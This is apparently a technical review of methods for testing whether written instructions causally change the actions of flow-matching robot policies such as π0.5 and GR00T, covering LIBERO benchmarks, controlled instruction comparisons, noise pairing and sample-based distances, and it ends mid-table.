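# Testing whether language instructions change the actions of diffusion and flow-matching robot policies

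## How a denoising robot policy turns an instruction into motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that maps camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's own state to movements. Most VLAs build on a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. Many produce movement by denoising, in which a second, smaller network starts from random numbers and turns them, over a few steps, into a short sequence of robot commands. The instruction is supposed to determine which of the tasks possible in a scene the robot carries out, but often the scene determines this instead.

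In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5, a denoising VLA from Physical Intelligence, to pick up one of three identical white cups on a table. The training data contained 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. When instructed to pick up the left cup, the arm went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials and picked it up all 8 times. When instructed to pick up the right cup, it took the middle one in 7 of 10. Fang and colleagues attribute these competent executions of the wrong task to a vision shortcut, meaning that the scene, instead of the instruction, determines which task the policy performs. The instruction may still have had some effect, since no trial with the instruction "middle" ended at an outer cup, but ten trials per instruction are too few to say how much.

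Testing whether an instruction causes a movement requires knowing where the instruction enters the policy's computation, what other inputs enter with it, and where randomness enters.

### One control cycle

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes the cycle of π0.5's predecessor, including its timing. The policy receives two or three camera images, the instruction, and a vector of joint angles. Image encoders turn each image into tokens, the same kind of vectors that represent pieces of text. The backbone, a pretrained 3-billion-parameter vision-language model called PaliGemma, then processes the image and instruction tokens in one pass.

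The backbone is a transformer, a stack of layers in which tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It then compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens that token can attend to, and adds up their values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The keys and values of the image and instruction tokens stay the same while the policy computes one set of movements, so the program stores them. The instruction reaches the rest of the model through these stored keys and values, which are called the prefix keys and values.

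Next the program draws random noise in the shape of an action chunk, which in π0 is a sequence of 50 commands. The action expert, a network of about 300 million parameters, runs ten times over this chunk. Each run reuses the stored keys and values and moves the chunk closer to usable actions. On an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, Black and colleagues measured 14 milliseconds for the image encoders, 32 for the backbone and 27 for all ten action expert runs, or 73 in total.

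The robot then executes part of the chunk without using new camera images. Robots that take 50 commands a second execute 25 of them (0.5 seconds of motion) before the policy runs again, and robots that take 20 a second execute 16 (0.8 seconds). Each new run uses new images, the same instruction and fresh noise.

Ten seconds of motion at 50 commands a second therefore takes twenty cycles. Each cycle uses the instruction and new images, which show the results of earlier cycles. Once the arm has started towards the middle cup, the new images resemble demonstrations in which the arm nearly always went on to the middle cup. An early wrong turn can make later ones more likely, so a complete trial mixes the effect of the words with the effect of where the arm has already gone, whereas a single chunk computed from fixed images does not.

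A tester can sample another action chunk for the same images and instruction just by drawing new noise and running the action expert for another 27 milliseconds. Changing the instruction also requires a new backbone pass, because the stored keys and values that depend on the words must be recomputed.

### From noise to an action chunk

π0 and its relatives learn to denoise by flow matching. Training takes a demonstrated action chunk a, draws noise ε of the same shape, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

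x_t = (1 − t)·ε + t·a

The number t is the flow time. At t = 0 the blend is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the finished action. As t rises, x_t travels in a straight line from one to the other, with constant velocity a − ε. The action expert v receives the blend, the flow time and the observation o, which comprises the images, the instruction and the robot's state. Training adjusts the network to make its output match that velocity, by minimising the average squared error:

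L = E ‖ v(x_t, t, o) − (a − ε) ‖²

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) writes the path and the loss this way for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. The signs differ in other papers. Black and colleagues print the target as noise minus action, but this is inconsistent with their own forward update, which starts from noise at t = 0 and so needs a velocity of action minus noise. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (Izzo, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) runs flow time the other way, from 1 for noise down to 0 for the action. Its target is noise minus action and its sampler subtracts it at each step, so the procedure is equivalent.

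To produce an action, the program starts from a fresh draw of noise, x_0 = ε, and repeats the Euler update, the simplest way of following a velocity in finite steps:

x_(t+δ) = x_t + δ·v(x_t, t, o)

With ten steps, δ is 0.1. Each evaluation of v followed by an update is one denoising step.

Because the training loss is squared error, the network's best prediction is the average velocity over all the pairs of noise and action that could have produced the same blend. At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, so the ideal first velocity points from the noise towards the average of all actions that fit the observation. Black and colleagues suspect that this average is hard to learn, because images and an instruction constrain the right action far more tightly than a caption constrains a picture. They therefore train more often on values of t near the noisy end.

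In a toy version of the three-cup example, an action is a single number: −1 to reach for the left cup, 0 for the middle one and +1 for the right. Suppose the starting noise is 0.6. A network that has learned to associate the word "left" with −1 then predicts a velocity of −1.6 at every step, and ten time steps of 0.1 move the action from 0.6 to −1. With the word "middle", the velocity is −0.6 and the action ends at 0. Both runs start from the same noise, so the difference in the final action comes entirely from the word.

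Suppose a network ignores the instruction but has otherwise learned the 22 demonstrations perfectly. It can only reproduce their mixture, which is 20 parts middle, one part left and one part right. In one dimension, an exact flow keeps the noise draws in their original order. Whatever the instruction, the lowest 1/22 of draws, those below about −1.69, therefore end at the left cup, the highest 1/22 end at the right cup, and the rest end at the middle cup. When asked for the left cup, this policy occasionally picks it up by chance. Its training error is also low, since it fits 20 of the 22 demonstrations without the instruction. Real action chunks have hundreds of dimensions and real networks are not exact, but the same two problems appear. The noise can determine which object the robot picks up, and when the data is lopsided, using the instruction reduces the training error only slightly.

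The Euler update draws no random numbers, so the only randomness in the usual flow-matching sampler comes from the starting noise ε. For fixed images, instruction, robot state and ε, the sampler is deterministic and returns the same chunk every time, apart from small rounding differences in parallel arithmetic. One can therefore hold ε fixed, change only the instruction, and attribute the change in the chunk to the instruction. At the first denoising step, the two runs differ only in their prefix keys and values. From the second step on, their partly denoised chunks also differ, and either difference can make the velocities diverge.

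The original diffusion sampler, DDPM, removes some of the estimated noise at each step and then adds a smaller amount of fresh random noise, except at the last step, so the starting noise alone does not determine the result. Repeating a run exactly, or comparing two instructions with the same randomness, requires reusing the random draws from every step. In its usual setting, a common variant called DDIM adds no fresh noise, so it is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed.

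### How the instruction reaches the action expert

In π0 the backbone and the action expert are one transformer with two sets of weights. The larger set processes the images and the instruction, and the smaller set processes the robot's state and the noisy actions. The two sets interact only in the attention layers. Black and colleagues sort the tokens into three blocks, in the order images and instruction, robot state, noisy actions. Each token can attend to its own block and earlier blocks, but not to later ones. The noisy actions can therefore attend to the instruction at each of the 18 layers. Because the backbone receives no information from the actions, the prefix keys and values can be stored once and reused.

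π0.5 keeps the arrangement. Izzo and colleagues spell out how the layers line up: layer i of the action expert uses the keys and values that layer i of the backbone computed from its own input. The expert thus receives a separate set of prefix states at every depth, with no single summary vector through which the whole instruction has to pass. An experimenter who replaces the keys and values at one layer leaves the other 17 sets in place.

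SmolVLA, a much smaller model with 450 million parameters, has an interleaved action expert. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes it as alternating between cross-attention layers, where the action tokens supply the queries and the backbone supplies the keys and values, and self-attention layers, where the action tokens exchange information among themselves. Izzo and colleagues use one formula for both SmolVLA and π0.5, in which every expert layer uses the stored prefix of the corresponding backbone layer. The two descriptions differ slightly on which layers have access to the backbone, so it is worth checking the released code before cutting or replacing that connection.

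GR00T N1.7 separates the parts further. According to Wulff and Cangelosi, its backbone encodes the images and the instruction into embeddings, and a separate 32-layer diffusion transformer takes these in through cross-attention, with self-attention layers in between. By default, a mask based on token type lets the instruction tokens through only at every fourth layer, starting with the first, so 8 of the 32 layers have direct access to them.

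| Model | Connection between backbone and action expert | Expert layers with direct access to instruction tokens | Usual number of denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Joint attention, layer by layer | All 18 | 10 |
| π0.5 | Joint attention, layer by layer | All 18 | 10 |
| SmolVLA | Cross-attention alternating with self-attention | Every second layer, if the alternation is strict (32 layers in the LIBERO version) | 10 |
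| GR00T N1.7 | Cross-attention to embeddings, masked by token type | 8 of 32 | 4 in the earlier version N1.5 |

The number of steps is a sampler setting, and Izzo and colleagues point out that it can be changed without retraining. It still belongs in any report of a test, because "the second step" refers to a different flow time when the number of steps changes. Each update covers a tenth of the path with 10 steps and a quarter with 4.

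In π0, image tokens can carry information about the instruction, because the images and instruction share the first attention block and every token in a block attends to every other. The first layer of the backbone computes its keys and values before attention mixes information across positions, so those at image positions don't yet depend on the instruction. After that layer, the state at an image position may depend on the words. For example, the state for the patch that shows the left cup can differ between "pick up the left cup" and "pick up the middle cup". The keys and values at image positions can therefore carry information about the instruction from the second layer on. Likewise, the states at instruction positions can carry information about the images.

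Blocking the action expert's access to the instruction tokens therefore does not remove the instruction from π0. The policy could still follow the instruction through the image tokens alone. Conversely, an experiment that copies only the keys and values of the instruction tokens may transfer only part of the instruction's effect. Whether this holds for another model depends on its backbone. In a causal backbone, tokens cannot attend to later ones, so image tokens placed before the text contain no information from the instruction. A mask by token type, like the one in GR00T N1.7, then separates the instruction from the image states much more cleanly.

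Fang and colleagues suggest that the instruction may also have little influence because a typical VLA processes only a few dozen language tokens alongside hundreds or thousands of visual ones. This is a conjecture. Attention weights are learned, so a network can put most of its weight on a single token out of a thousand if training rewards it. The lopsided demonstrations are a better-supported explanation. When Fang and colleagues removed the object that the policy had learned to pick up, the models they tested followed changed instructions more often.

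### LIBERO and its four suites

Most published tests use LIBERO, a simulation benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Researchers usually fine-tune a VLA on LIBERO's demonstrations and then measure how often it completes the same tasks. The benchmark's four most-used suites have ten tasks each and differ in how much information the instruction adds to the camera images.

In LIBERO-Spatial, the goal is always to put a bowl on a plate, and the tasks differ in where the bowl starts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) classes the instruction as redundant by construction because the layout already identifies the task. Each LIBERO-Object task involves a different grocery item, such as putting the alphabet soup in the basket. LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, consists of longer tasks with several stages. LIBERO-Goal is the only suite that uses one scene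 for all its tasks. The same objects are on the table whether the instruction is to open a drawer or put a bowl on the stove, so the first image cannot identify the task.

A high score on the other three suites is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses its instructions. Fang and colleagues checked this by leaving the instruction out. With instructions, π0.5 completed between 92.4% and 98.8% of the trials in each suite. Without them, it completed 68.2% on LIBERO-Spatial, 56.6% on LIBERO-Object and 71.6% on LIBERO-Long, but only 10.2% on LIBERO-Goal, about the 10% that a policy would score by carrying out the same one of that suite's ten tasks in every trial.

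## Stating the claim and choosing the instructions to compare

π0.5's collapse on LIBERO-Goal without instructions, which Fang and colleagues measured, shows that the policy needs its instructions there, but not how much of their meaning it uses. A policy that treated the suite's ten sentences as ten arbitrary labels, one per trained task, could collapse in the same way. "The policy follows instructions" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

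### Four claims

The weakest claim is that the model encodes the instruction, meaning that its internal states differ with the words. The usual check is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover the instruction from those states. Grant and colleagues trained probes to recognise the type of prompt (correct, empty, negated and so on) and got over 99% accuracy in the late layers of every language-conditioned model they tested, even where the prompt hardly affected behaviour. But telling an empty prompt from a full one is easy, so this accuracy is little evidence that the states specify a particular object. Even if a probe could recover the object, the model might neither locate it in the image nor use it to guide the arm, as *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) points out.

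A stronger claim is that changing the instruction changes the action. To test this, one must hold the images and the robot's state fixed, change the words, and check whether the actions differ more than they do across repeated samples with the same words. Wulff and Cangelosi test this claim. They score every prediction against the original demonstration, even when they reverse a direction in the instruction and that demonstration is no longer correct. So they conclude that language influences the action, but don't claim that the models interpret it correctly.

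To claim that the action changes in the instructed direction, a tester needs to predict that direction in advance, for example "the hand will go left". *LA4VLA* (2026), which proposes pretraining policies on instructions and actions without images, compares where the arm ends up under opposite instructions. When the policy was given a different image from the same scene, the two sets of endpoints no longer separated clearly. When it was given an image from the opposite motion, the endpoints moved towards the direction the image suggested. Measuring only how much the action changed would not distinguish this error from following the instruction.

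The last claim is that the task succeeds because of the instruction. To support it, the tester has to run complete trials from the same starting states and show that the robot completes task A more often when told to do A than when told to do something else. A high success rate under instruction A alone is not enough. Moving in the right direction does not guarantee success either. Fang and colleagues count contact with the named object separately from task completion. In a scene where one cup could go to three destinations, π0.5 scored reasonably on contact but poorly on completion for the rarely demonstrated goals.

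If a policy's success depends on the instruction, then the instruction must change some of its actions and some of its internal state. But an instruction can change the internal state without changing any actions, and it can change actions without affecting success.

### The instruction effect

For a fixed observation o, comprising the images and the robot's state, a policy has a distribution over action chunks for every possible instruction. The instruction effect of replacing instruction A with instruction B is the difference between

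p(a | o, A) and p(a | o, B)

The effect is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and distributions with the same average can still differ. For example, if A sends the arm left half the time and right half the time, while B always sends it to the middle, the average position is the same but the behaviour is different.

The effect is specific to one pair of instructions and one observation. The same policy may act differently for "bowl" and "bottle" but not for "left" and "right", or respond to the words before it grasps an object but not afterwards. A claim that a policy "uses language" should therefore name the instruction pairs and states tested.

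Because the tester chooses the instruction, a difference between the action distributions is caused by the instruction. Comparing trials from the training data would not establish this, because the scene usually changes along with the instruction in those trials.

### Why the test scene must allow two tasks

Suppose one training scene always came with the instruction "open the drawer", while a second came with "open the drawer" half the time and "put the bowl on the plate" the other half. The table gives the probability that the robot opens the drawer, for a policy that uses the instruction and for one that ignores it but otherwise fits the training data perfectly.

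| Scene in training | Instruction at test | Policy uses the instruction | Policy ignores the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "open the drawer" | "open the drawer" | 1 | 1 |
| Always "open the drawer" | "put the bowl on the plate" | 0 | 1 |
| Both tasks, equally often | "open the drawer" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both tasks, equally often | "put the bowl on the plate" | 0 | 0.5 |

An ordinary benchmark with one task per scene measures only the top row, where no number of trials will distinguish the two policies. Changing the instruction can tell them apart, but only if a bowl and a plate are within reach, because otherwise even a perfect policy has no correct action to take.

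Training has the same blind spot. *APT* (2026), a paper on pretraining the action expert, bounds how much the instruction can help to predict the action once the image v is known:

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction ℓ adds about the action, and the right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. The lowest loss a vision-only policy can reach is therefore at most H(ℓ | v) above that of a policy with both inputs. If each scene always comes with the same instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero and ignoring the words does not raise the lowest possible loss. For the lopsided three-cup demonstrations, H(ℓ | v) is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for a balanced set. The proof uses log-likelihood as the loss, whereas flow matching uses squared error, but the same reasoning applies because words that can be predicted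 from the scene cannot improve the action prediction.

*LangForce* (2026) starts from the same bound and concludes that such data prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already gives. I think this is too strong for actual policies, because the bound limits what the fine-tuning data rewards, and a policy can already have this dependence from its backbone's pretraining.

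In an example from Fang and colleagues, π0.5 completed the task with a cube in 5 of 10 trials and with a basketball in 6 of 10, although the fine-tuning demonstrations for that scene covered only a cup.

Adding objects can make an uninformative scene useful. *CAST* (2025), which adds alternative instruction labels to existing robot data, reports that a standard VLA often wavered between placing an object in a pot and placing it on a cloth when distractors made both plausible. The same model succeeded twice as often when trained with the extra labels. Even when two tasks are feasible, another detail in the scene can reveal which one is intended. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), the training images contained visual cues that matched the instruction, and the baseline model followed the cue when the two conflicted at test time. A tester should therefore use exactly the same images for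 both instructions.

### What each change of wording tests

A policy responds correctly to a changed instruction if it does what a person would understand the new instruction to mean. Some changes require a specific movement, but others have no single correct response.

A paraphrase should leave the task unchanged, so the policy should behave the same way when given one. Passing this test proves little by itself, because a policy that ignores language also passes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found models largely insensitive to reworded instructions, and further experiments indicated that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether.

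Replacing a word with a more general one, such as "apple" with "fruit", should also leave the robot's action unchanged if only one object in the scene fits the new word. If several fit, any of them is a correct choice. Wulff and Cangelosi expected general words to have a larger effect than synonyms and a smaller one than names of absent objects. That ranking concerns how much information the words lose, whereas the correct action depends on which objects are in the scene.

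The clearest test is to change the instruction to name another feasible object or goal, because the tester then knows how the correct action should change. The best pairs of instructions require the same motor skill. Fang and colleagues used Coke, Sprite and Fanta cans, which differ only in appearance, and π0.5 made errors on the two that were rarely demonstrated. It could evidently grasp a can of that shape, so a missing grasping skill probably doesn't explain the errors.

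Reversing a direction in the instruction should reverse the corresponding part of the robot's movement. This test applies only to words that describe a direction. Wulff and Cangelosi change "left" to "right" in "the left plate" but keep the "up" in "pick up", and they drop instructions that contain no directional word.

If an instruction names an object that isn't in the scene, the policy has no correct task to perform. Stopping would be sensible, but robot demonstrations rarely show a robot declining to act. In *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test policies with small contradictions of this kind, such as asking for a white bowl when the only bowls are black, or for a wine bottle to go under a cabinet where it cannot fit. They argue that a policy that grounds its language should fail or abstain. On LIBERO-Goal,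 π0.5 completed the original task in 93.8% of trials when the instruction gave a wrong object attribute and 93.6% when it gave an impossible spatial relation, compared with 97.6% with normal instructions.

Zhang and colleagues' term for this, "linguistic blindness", doesn't fit the LIBERO-Goal result well. π0.5 rarely succeeds in that suite without an instruction, so words such as "wine bottle" and "cabinet" must determine which task it attempts, even though "under" has almost no effect. The wrong-attribute test is also debatable, since a person asked for the white bowl might reasonably hand over the only bowl available. Putting a bottle on top of a cabinet when asked to put it underneath is a clearer error.

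A robot can follow a negated instruction by doing anything except the named task, including nothing. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 of 30 when they asked for the task normally. This is strong evidence that the policy ignored "do not", but no evidence that it ignored the rest of the sentence.

A null instruction, such as an empty string, specifies no task, so it shows what the policy does in response to the scene alone. Switching the instruction mid-episode tests whether language still affects the policy's actions after the robot has started moving. The policy should abandon the old task and begin the new one from the arm's current position. If the training data never paired that position with the new instruction, the policy may fail because the state is unfamiliar, not because it ignores language, so the fairest time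 to switch is when both tasks pass through the same state.

### Controls

An empty string may itself be an unfamiliar input that breaks the policy. On LIBERO-Object, Grant and colleagues measured 96.0% success without an instruction for OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that predicts actions directly instead of denoising them, but 31.6% for π0.5 and no successes in 500 trials for SmolVLA. SmolVLA also failed all 12 trials with an empty, one-token or irrelevant prompt, and succeeded in 11 of 12 with the true instruction. It may depend heavily on the words, or it may move poorly whenever the text is unlike anything in its fine-tuning data. Success rates can't distinguish these explanations, but watching the failures helps. If the robot coherently performs another task, that suggests the policy is using the scene to select a default task, whereas aimless motion suggests the policy has broken down.

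Success rates can differ between null instructions. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". With the paper's steering method added, π0 completed 96.2% of LIBERO-Object trials and 5.4% of LIBERO-Goal trials. Fang and colleagues measured 26.8% on LIBERO-Object for π0 with no instruction and without the steering method. The steering method may explain part of the difference between the two LIBERO-Object results, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, but the difference is a good reason to test more than one null instruction.

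The length of the replacement also matters, because in a model that numbers its tokens consecutively, a shorter instruction shifts the position of every token after it. Grant and colleagues avoid this by using a filler string of function words with as many tokens as the true instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 trials (8%) with the filler and 139 of 150 with the true instruction. They measured a similar rate, 5.8%, with an empty string, so shifted positions probably did not cause the low success rate there. The filler is still meaningless text, though, and another training instruction is the only replacement that the policy is certain to have been trained on.

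Paraphrases provide a baseline for how much the actions change when the wording changes but the task does not. If "put the bowl on the stove" and "set the bowl on the stove" already give different actions, then an equally large difference after replacing "bowl" with "bottle" is no evidence that the policy distinguishes the objects. One paraphrase is too few, because some rewordings disrupt the policy more than others. LIBERO-Para, a set of 4,092 paraphrase tests, changes the action wording in 870 cases, the object wording in 259 and both in 2,963. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared LIBERO-Para with the language changes in LIBERO-Plus and warns that a single score for language robustness would depend substantially on how the testers built the changes. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) uses translation, a more extreme change that keeps the meaning but replaces nearly all the words.

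Finally, the tester must check that the policy can perform the alternative task, for example by removing the competing object. When Fang and colleagues did this, π0.5's success on changed instructions rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so the policy had the skill to complete many of the trials it had failed. The remaining failures may reflect missing skill, so they should not count as evidence that the policy ignored the instructions.

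This check is easy on LIBERO-Goal because the policy has trained on all ten tasks in the same scene. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) pairs each of 100 starting states, ten per task, with the original instruction, a fixed paraphrase and the next task's instruction. Each "wrong" instruction is the correct one for another task in the set, and its success rate there shows whether the policy has the skill.

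### One LIBERO-Goal scene as a list of comparisons

The LIBERO-Goal scene includes a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle, a stove and a cabinet. The base instruction in the table is "put the bowl on the stove" unless a row lists a different one.

| Instruction | Type of change | Prediction if the policy follows the words |
|---|---|---|
| "put the bowl on the stove", with new noise | None | Same task; the spread shows the variation due to sampling |
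| "set the bowl on the stove" | Paraphrase | Same task, with no more change than new noise produces |
| "put the dish on the stove" | More general word | The bowl or the plate goes on the stove |
| "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" | Another object, trained task | The hand heads for the bottle from the first chunk |
| "put the bowl on the plate" | Another destination, trained task | Little change until the gripper holds the bowl, then the arm carries it to the plate |
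| "put the wine bottle on the stove" | Untrained combination of familiar parts | The hand heads for the bottle, then carries it to the stove |
| "push the plate to the back of the stove", against "to the front" | Reversed direction | The push goes the opposite way |
| "put the teapot on the stove" | Absent object | No correct task; stopping is reasonable |
| "put the wine bottle under the cabinet", against "on top of" | Impossible relation | The bottle does not end up on top |
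| "do not put the bowl on the stove" | Negation | Anything except the bowl on the stove |
| Empty string | Null | No correct task; the actions show the default for this scene |
| Function words with the same number of tokens | Length-matched filler | No correct task; a difference from the empty string may come from length |
| "put the bowl on the plate", once the gripper holds the bowl | Switch in mid-episode | The arm turns towards the plate |

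A policy that ignores the instruction will give the same distribution of actions in every row except the mid-episode switch, which starts from a different state and needs to be compared with a run without the switch. The two trained alternatives show why the tester must choose when to measure. Asking for the bottle should change the first movement, but asking for the bowl to be moved to the plate should not, so an unchanged first chunk is a failure only for the bottle instruction.

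Passing the tests in both of those rows would still not show that the policy understands the words. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* describes instruction-conditioned retrieval, in which the instruction selects a familiar trajectory or location and vision only adapts the execution. Such a policy could complete all ten trained tasks. But if asked to put the wine bottle on the stove, it might take the bottle to the cabinet or put the bowl on the stove, because those trained tasks share words with the request.

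## Measuring the change in sampled actions from a single state

The comparisons in that table require measuring how much the actions change. The method that takes the least effort doesn't move the robot. The tester saves one observation, samples action chunks for it under two instructions, and compares the two sets.

### The procedure

1. Save an observation from a moment when the two instructions call for different movements. For "bowl" against "wine bottle", that is before the hand has set off.
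2. Draw N arrays of random noise, ε_1 to ε_N, and store them.
3. Run the backbone once for instruction A and once for instruction B. Then run the action expert from every stored array with each set of prefix keys and values. This gives chunks a_1 to a_N under A and b_1 to b_N under B, where a_i and b_i start from the same noise.
4. Keep the commands that the robot would execute, and rescale the action dimensions to make them comparable.
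5. Compare the two sets.

Starting a_i and b_i from the same array is called noise pairing. At the speeds Black and colleagues measured for π0, sampling from 100 arrays under each of two instructions takes about 5.5 seconds, nearly all of it in the action expert. Running instruction A twice from the same arrays is also a useful check, because the two results should differ only by rounding. Any larger difference means that something other than the starting array is random.

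The sampler is one possible cause. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a flow-matching policy that adds fresh Gaussian noise at each of its ten denoising steps, even during evaluation. As with DDPM, paired samples must then share that noise too.

The same policy shows why step 4 matters. Each chunk has 50 steps of 32 numbers, but the robot executes only the first 5 steps, and only 7 numbers in each step control it. A distance over the whole chunk would mix the 35 numbers that move the robot with 1,565 that do not.

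The remaining numbers have different units, such as metres for the hand's position and radians for its rotation. *ScaleVLA* (2026) rescales actions by the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, which is also sensible here. The actions sampled under the two instructions need the same scaling constants, because standardising each set by its own mean and spread would erase much of the difference that the tester is looking for.

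### Why one number is not enough

The paired difference for noise array i is d_i = a_i − b_i, and the average size of these differences is the mean of ‖d_i‖. With a deterministic sampler, a single paired difference larger than rounding error proves that the instruction changed that chunk, but not that the policy behaves differently over many draws.

Suppose an action is a single number, and the policy turns standard normal noise e into the action e under instruction A and −e under instruction B. Because the standard normal distribution is symmetric about zero, the actions follow it under both instructions. The instruction effect is therefore zero, and nobody could tell from a collection of sampled actions which instruction the policy had received. Yet the two actions produced from the same noise differ by 2|e|, which averages 2√(2/π), or about 1.60. Two independent draws from a standard normal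 differ by only about 1.13 on average.

A distance between the two distributions is correctly zero in this example, but it can require many more samples than paired differences to detect a small shift. Suppose B adds 0.1 to every action, while the noise spreads the actions with a standard deviation of 1. Every pair then differs by exactly 0.1. Without pairing, a tester would need about 1,570 samples per instruction for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% level. The paired differences also identify the noise draws for which changing the instruction changes the action, which a distance between distributions cannot do.

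How much pairing helps depends on whether the noise does the same thing under both instructions. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *ε̃*, work out an idealised case. If the correct actions for a given input follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ over the steps of the chunk, a perfectly trained flow produces

a = μ + Σ^½ ε

If the action distributions under the two instructions have the same covariance Σ, the noise term cancels and every paired difference equals μ_A − μ_B. Otherwise, each difference also includes (Σ_A^½ − Σ_B^½)ε, which averages to zero over many draws.

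### What the initial noise does by itself

Real policies behave roughly this way. Lee and colleagues ran π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 120 inputs with the same 64 noise arrays. They averaged each array over the steps of the chunk, giving one number per action dimension, and compared the direction of this temporal mean with the direction of the array's average effect on the actions across inputs. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.98 for π0, 0.96 for π0.5 and 0.87 for GR00T N1.7. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the temporal mean contains 10% of the noise's energy but causes 62% of the noise-induced variance in the actions.

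For GR00T N1.7, they also compared the pushes that a single noise array gave under different inputs, and the average cosine was 0.87 on one robot dataset and 0.95 on another. Those inputs differed in their images as well as their instructions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. But if a noise array pushes actions in a similar direction across different scenes, it probably also does so across two instructions in one scene, and pairing should remove much of its effect.

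Reversing the sign of the noise nearly reversed the push, with cosines between −0.93 and −0.99. A tester can therefore estimate an average action more precisely by running the policy with both ε_i and −ε_i for each noise sample. The two runs are not independent, so a statistical test must treat each pair as one unit.

The choice of noise can also determine whether a task succeeds. *Boltz-Flow* (2026) reports that, for a fixed observation and a frozen policy, the chunk's error relative to the demonstration varies substantially with the noise. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which the same scene and instruction lead to both successful and failed trajectories.

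In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) changed only the noise. They used one constant noise array for the whole trial, instead of drawing fresh noise in every control cycle, and searched for arrays that worked well. The best array beat fresh noise in 46 of 51 combinations of task and policy. The policies included SmolVLA, π0 and GR00T N1.5. On LIBERO-Goal, choosing an array for each task raised SmolVLA's success rate by 12.8 percentage points. GR00T N1.5's success rate at putting an eggplant in a sink rose from 21% to 100%.

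Their widest range of success rates came from policies without language. In simulated cube picking, success rates ranged from about 5% to nearly 100% across 400 noise arrays. On a real robot, the policy picked up a cube in 80% of trials with fresh noise, 98% with one constant array, and 2 of 50 with another. So two trials that differ in both instruction and noise can have opposite outcomes because of the noise alone.

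In *UniSteer*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason why noise is such an effective control. They show that for a fixed input, the exact flow maps noise to actions one-to-one and reaches every possible action, provided that the velocity doesn't change too abruptly between nearby noisy chunks. Under this condition, an instruction can change how probable an action is but can't make it impossible. They trained a small network to choose the noise for a frozen policy with π0's architecture, using rewards and human corrections. Average success on four real tasks rose from 20% to 90%. A method that learned to choose the noise from rewards alone reached 55%.

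Noise can hurt ordinary performance too. Lee and colleagues retrained π0.5 to respond less to noise and removed the temporal mean from each array. In 50 real-robot trials each, this policy succeeded 68% of the time and a baseline fine-tuned on the same demonstrations succeeded 40% of the time. The 95% intervals, 54–79% and 28–54%, barely touch.

### Three distances between sets of actions

A tester can sample action chunks from a flow-matching policy but cannot easily compute the probability density of a given chunk. *JKO-GRPO* (2026) explains that this density has no closed form, because computing it requires integrating the divergence of the velocity along the whole path. The tester therefore cannot use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions by their probabilities, in its simplest form. It is easy to compute for policies that output discrete action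 tokens, and *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) uses it in that setting to compare two models. For a denoising policy, distances that need only samples are more practical.

Let X and X′ be independent actions under instruction A, and Y and Y′ independent actions under B. The energy distance is

E(A, B) = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

The energy distance compares the distances between actions sampled under different instructions with the distances between actions sampled under the same instruction. With Euclidean distance, it is zero only if the two action distributions are identical. Some definitions include a square root, so a report should specify which version it uses.

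The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distance with a similarity function k, called a kernel:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2·E k(X, Y)

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²), where h sets how close two actions must be to count as similar. The tester should fix h before looking at the labels, for example at the median pairwise distance among the pooled samples. With negative distance as the kernel, the formula becomes the energy distance, which doesn't need h. *Efficient Speech Language Modeling via Energy Distance in Continuous Latent Space* (2025), a paper on speech generation, gives the general definitions and the conditions under which each works as a distance.

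The 1-Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance the actions under A must move for their distribution to match the one under B. In one dimension, with equally many samples, one sorts both sets and averages the absolute differences between values of the same rank. For long chunks, the sliced version projects the actions onto many random directions and averages the resulting one-dimensional distances. *Transport Discrepancy as a Reliability Signal for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the sliced version of the related 2-Wasserstein distance, which squares the distances moved.

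Noise pairing matches each action under A with one under B, while W₁ is the mean distance under the matching that minimizes it. The mean paired difference therefore cannot be smaller than W₁. If all the paired differences are tiny, the distributions must be close, but paired differences can be large even when the distributions are close.

The table gives the exact values for three one-dimensional cases. The MMD uses a Gaussian kernel with h = 1.

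| Actions under A and B | Difference in means | Energy distance | MMD² | W₁ | Mean paired difference |
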